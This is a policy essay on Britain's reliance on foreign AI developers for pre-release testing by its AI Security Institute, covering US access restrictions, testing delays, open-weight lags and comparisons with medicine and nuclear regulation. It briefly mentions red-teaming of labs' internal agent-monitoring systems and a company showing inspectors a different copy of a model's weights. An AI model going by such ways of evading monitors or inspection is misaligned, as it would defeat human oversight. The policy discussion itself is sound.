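Congress could make every American developer accept an audit. The British Parliament could set conditions only on what those companies do in Britain, and they do most of their training elsewhere. Britain's dependence on foreign developers affects far more than testing, and on 7 July 2026 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee criticised the government for having no clear plan to deal with it. *Science diplomacy* (2026), the committee's report, cited as its evidence on AI the American order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models in June.

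Ministers had been relying on leverage, the idea that Britain needn't own a whole technology if it has something its partners want. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, doubted this would be enough. In Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, she warned that Britain risked "having its access cut off at the whim of its partners". On 9 July she told the Commons the order had proved that "there is actually a kill switch", according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026). The committee asked ministers to say which technologies Britain should control itself and which it could safely get from allies. Ministers had refused to publish such a list, citing national security. Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty* quotes the committee's reply that the secrecy was unlikely to hide anything from Russia or China but left British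 companies "in the dark".

The committee's inquiry looked mainly at health, quantum technology and space, and it wasn't about AISI. But its worry leads to a pessimistic argument about external oversight:

1. Nearly all frontier developers answer to the United States or China.
2. Another country's testers can see an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.
3. The developer's home government can overrule that agreement.
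4. Testing that begins only at release comes too late to matter.

If all four claims are true, every other country's oversight of frontier AI lasts only as long as Washington or Beijing allows it. But if the claim about lateness is false, a home government can take away only other countries' early access to a model.

### Whose companies, and whose consent

Google DeepMind is harder to classify by nationality than the other leading Western developers, which are plainly American. It has its headquarters in London, but Google, an American company, has owned it since 2014. Onwurah told the Commons that the sale was among the things Britain should most regret. Parliament could still pass a law binding the company's London staff and offices, but Alphabet, Google's parent, could respond by moving the work to California. Britain therefore has some bargaining power but not control.

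Developers' consent matters in Britain only because Parliament has not replaced it with a legal duty. In August 2026 Narayan defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). If Britain required testing by law, a developer would have to either show AISI a model or keep it off the British market. The EU can already demand access, but only to models on its own market.

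### How long Washington could hold out

The US government showed in 2026 that it can overrule a developer. Anthropic seemed willing to share Mythos 5.1 more widely. Stan quotes its announcement that it was working with the US government to reach more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible".

But the restrictions tended to be short. The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline lasted 18 days, and AISI's publicly known interruption lasted 17. The limits on GPT-5.6 ended after 12 days, "on Washington's schedule", according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026). Foreign organisations waited longer for the Mythos models.

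A rule that American agencies must review every model before release would be hard to sustain. Anthropic and OpenAI released five notable models in September 2026. If reviewers took 30 days per model, the maximum in the June executive order, and handled two at a time, they would need 90 days to get through one month's releases from these two companies. The US centre's budget may not cover even two thorough reviews at a time, although the National Security Agency can do some of the work. Reviewers would have to be less thorough, or the backlog would grow until somebody allowed models to be released without a full review.

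But the US government needs testers only if it wants models tested. It could easily instruct developers never to show AISI anything. Unlike the June order, which cut off paying customers, this instruction would not reduce developers' sales, so it would not create the commercial pressure that probably helped to end that order. The United States would mainly lose the help of a friendly and much better funded institute, and an administration that told its own testers to stop publishing might not mind losing that help.

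After the October reversal, American developers can give the British government early access without going against the administration, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. But the reversal also doesn't guarantee Britain that access, because the companies are only permitted to share and the White House can withdraw its permission. A lasting ban looks unlikely, mainly because the stated reason for the request was to secure American systems first, and that reason will no longer apply once they are secure.

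### Testing what everyone can get

Anyone can test a closed model once it is on sale, but only with its filters on, and the developer can close a tester's account if it objects to the work.

Open-weight models remove those limits because a tester who keeps a copy can repeat the work a year later on exactly the same model, and neither government can take the copy back.

The drawback is that open models lag behind, by four to seven months on AISI's cyber tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The US centre has found a wider gap. In May, CAISI (2026), as the centre was then called, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It later judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. The estimates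 differ partly because AISI tested only cyber skills, while the centre's figure for DeepSeek covers five subjects.

A lag of a few months between closed and open models is long enough for AISI's warnings to help defenders. Suppose AISI gets no early access, starts testing a closed model on launch day and needs six weeks. If an open model reaches the same level after four months, or about 17 weeks, hospitals and banks have about 11 weeks between AISI's warning and the open model's release. With a seven-month lag they have about 24. The lag used to be longer, and according to The Decoder, AISI has warned that defenders now have less time to prepare.

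Testing an open model can't lead to a recall. As The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out, no developer can enforce a guardrail after people have downloaded the weights. A tester who finds a dangerous weakness can still help possible victims prepare and press the developer to be more careful next time.

### Seventeen days in a seven-week lead

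How much a late start to testing matters depends on how soon a better model replaces the one under test. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch AI's count of how long each model led the Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in early 2024, the leading model has changed 17 times, and the median time in the lead has been about seven weeks.

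The table shows a hypothetical model that leads for exactly 49 days after launch. Its developer offers it to AISI 30 days before launch. AISI needs three weeks for a basic set of tests or six weeks for a thorough one.

| When AISI starts | Three-week test ends | Six-week test ends |
|---|---|---|
| On time, 30 days before launch | 9 days before launch | 12 days after launch |
| 17 days late | 8 days after launch | 29 days after launch |
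| On launch day | 21 days after launch | 42 days after launch |
| 40 days after launch | 61 days after launch | 82 days after launch |

A 17-day delay means a basic test finishes after launch instead of before it, so the developer can't fix the model before the public gets it. But the results still arrive 41 days before a better model overtakes it. If testing starts on launch day, a basic test finishes 28 days before the model loses its lead, and a thorough one only seven days before. If AISI waits 40 days after launch, the minimum for Mythos 5.1, a better model takes the lead before either test ends.

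Late results are still useful because customers keep using old models, and a flaw in one model may reappear in the company's next one. Half of the leading models also stay on top for more than seven weeks. A 17-day delay has little effect on what ministers learn about AI progress in general. According to Epoch AI, the top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 0.65 points in 17 days, whereas GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were about eight points apart. The delay may matter much more to people using a model that went on sale with an unrepaired fault.

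### Models that nobody outside can get

Open weights and launch-day testing don't help with a model that its developer uses but doesn't sell. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, some of whom feared that certain models may be too powerful ever to release. AISI's directors had raised the same problem in their letter to the prime minister.

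In the LessWrong post *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a METR chart to compare Anthropic's internal and public models from late February to late September 2026. He found an average gap of about five points on a capability index, or about four months of progress if that index moves at the same speed as Epoch AI's. Open models trail public closed ones by about four more months, so an outsider with only open models might be seeing abilities that the company had in-house eight months earlier. This rough estimate rests on one blogger's reading of one chart about one company, but it suggests that the gap is large.

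Two proposals would help testers catch up. Brinton wants companies to use only publicly released models for their internal research. On 30 November Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. Testers could examine the model during the pause even if it never went on sale.

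Amodei addressed his proposals to Congress, and a law passed anywhere else would be hard to apply to what Anthropic does inside its San Francisco offices. David Sacks, who advises the president on technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford such rules and small ones can't. The pessimistic argument is strongest for companies' private models, because other governments can test what companies sell or give away but need American or Chinese permission to examine the rest.

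### What a country without developers can use

Governments have tried several ways of making foreign technology companies co-operate, with mixed results.

**Market access.** Italy has had one clear success. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored it about four weeks later with an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for users to object to training on their data. A medium-sized country had changed a leading AI product, but the changes were easy to make, and OpenAI didn't have to show anyone an unreleased model.

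Companies can also stay out of a market. In 2024 Meta kept a version of its Llama model that handles images as well as text out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. When the Italian authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company answered that it did not operate in Italy. The authority blocked the service, but Italians could still download the weights. A government can use access to its market to change a product that a company wants to sell there, but this gives it little power to see a model that the company can profitably sell elsewhere first.

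Britain would also have to consider retaliation. Onwurah said its pharmaceutical agreement with the United States had won exemptions from tariffs but seemed to involve significant commitments on domestic policy. She thought patients' needs should drive decisions on health service spending and medicine prices. Like medicine prices, a law on testing AI could end up in a trade negotiation.

**Public purchasing.** A department could refuse to buy any model that AISI had not tested, and it wouldn't need an act of Parliament to do so. There is no well-known case of a government getting early access for its testers this way. Refusal works best before a department depends on its supplier, because a dependent department can't credibly threaten to leave at short notice, and Britain is late. Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip* describes another report by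 Onwurah's committee, which wanted a "period of over-correction" to end such lock-in. It wanted the government to use a break clause in its contract with the American company Palantir for a health service data platform, and to publish a costed exit plan by the end of 2026.

Large budgets don't guarantee that companies will comply, either. The Pentagon buys far more than any British department, yet in its dispute with Anthropic it blacklisted the company rather than getting its way.

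Hosting data centres does not necessarily let a country inspect what runs in them. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) estimates that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Foreign cloud companies manage most of the machines remotely through software called a control plane. Amro Awad, one of the researchers, warned that servers in Britain could become unusable if those companies or their governments restricted access. The foreign companies therefore have more leverage over Britain than Britain has over them.

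The British government has legal authority over data centres in Britain and their electricity. It could, for instance, require operators to report very large training runs. But Britain has 4% of the world's capacity, so the government would hear about few such runs, and a developer that disliked the rule could train somewhere else.

The Oxford researchers proposed that Britain develop advanced AI with Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, in a consortium modelled on the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. The House of Lords Library notes the view that complete digital sovereignty is unrealistic and that countries should collaborate and use more open technology. The consortium would partly meet that recommendation.

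Airbus shows that such a project can work but can take decades. European governments started it around 1970, and it first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003. Funding would also be hard to find. If five governments shared a budget the size of Anthropic's 2025 expenses, each would pay about $2.4 billion a year, some thirty times AISI's planned budget. They would get a model that their own testers could study, including its weights, and some protection if American companies cut them off, but no new right to examine GPT-6.2 Astra.

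Countries can also pool their markets, as the EU has done with its AI Act. This is probably the best form of joint action for oversight, because it costs little and a developer is less willing to give up 27 countries than one. Even so, the EU's cybersecurity agency spent months in talks before it could test Mythos 5.

The British government's idea of leverage is to have something that AI producers need. Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026) records a speaker in Parliament explaining it with an example. If Britain led in protein folding, Google might be less inclined to switch off ChatGPT (which belongs to OpenAI) when Britain took Denmark's side over Greenland. But a government can order the company to switch it off, and that government may not care who is good at protein folding.

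The Netherlands has leverage over countries that make AI because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. At America's urging, the Dutch government has kept the best of those machines from China since 2019. It would find it harder to withhold them from the United States, because they contain American parts.

AISI's leverage comes from its skill. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally to watch their own AI agents. The companies let a British government team look for holes in these defences, presumably because the team is good at it. This work is closer to the problem of unreleased models than any test of a finished product.

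AISI's skill earned it three years of access but did not prevent the White House's request in September. That skill may have helped to end the interruption, but according to NDTV Profit, Narayan said a summit with King Charles had helped ministers and technology executives to talk and had secured the breakthrough. Few countries could arrange a similar summit.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest work for AISI that nobody can cut off. It could help decide which testing firms are good enough to check AI used in British power stations or other critical infrastructure, and the country's accreditation service could then certify those firms. It could also develop ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. Both tasks concern the use of AI in Britain, where Parliament has full authority, and neither requires access to models before their release. They would make Britain safer but give it little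 information about upcoming models.

### Medicines regulators

Small countries already depend on larger ones to check dangerous products. Since January 2024, Britain's medicines regulator has offered a faster route for drugs that certain foreign regulators have approved, including those of the United States, the EU, Japan and Australia. It aims to decide straightforward cases within 60 days, but it still makes its own decision and can refuse approval.

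In AI, this would mean that AISI builds on the US centre's tests and smaller institutes build on AISI's. That would shorten the wait when the US insists on testing first, and countries with ten testers would gain most.

Reliance works for medicines because the first regulator can demand the full evidence from the manufacturer, and the second can see the first's assessment. The US centre can't demand anything, and it has largely stopped publishing its assessments. A reliance scheme for AI would need at least a confidential exchange of results, with enough detail for AISI to judge how thorough the American testing was. Developers can also change a model after it is tested, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, whereas a drug stays the same after approval.

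Rejecting an AI model also protects a country's people less than rejecting a medicine does. Few British patients will take a medicine that Britain has rejected, but an agent running on a rejected model in another country can still attack a British hospital.

### Nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies on agreements with the countries it inspects to check that they aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. North Korea ended its consent at the end of 2002 by expelling the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

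Consent to nuclear inspection is much harder to withdraw than consent to show AISI a model. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a country to give three months' notice of withdrawal and explain its reasons to the UN Security Council, which later imposed sanctions on North Korea. The public knew within days that the inspectors had gone, but learned of the White House's September request only from Politico.

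The comparison with nuclear inspections fails for AI because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, have volunteered only some civilian sites. A similar treaty for AI would require inspections everywhere except the two countries that build most of the frontier models. The countries that accepted nuclear inspections were also promised help with civilian nuclear power in return, and Britain has nothing so valuable to offer the United States.

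Uranium is also easier to inspect than an AI model. Inspectors can weigh it, seal its containers and point a camera at the door, and an enrichment plant is hard to hide. A model's weights are a file, so a company could show an inspector one copy while running another elsewhere.

The rule on notice is the part worth copying. Britain could ask the United States to promise 30 days' warning, with reasons, before withholding any model from AISI, and Andy Burnham could try to put the same rule into the G20 agreement he wants for 2027. The United States could still break the promise, but it would have to do so openly. If it kept the promise, AISI could use the 30 days to finish testing the models it already had.
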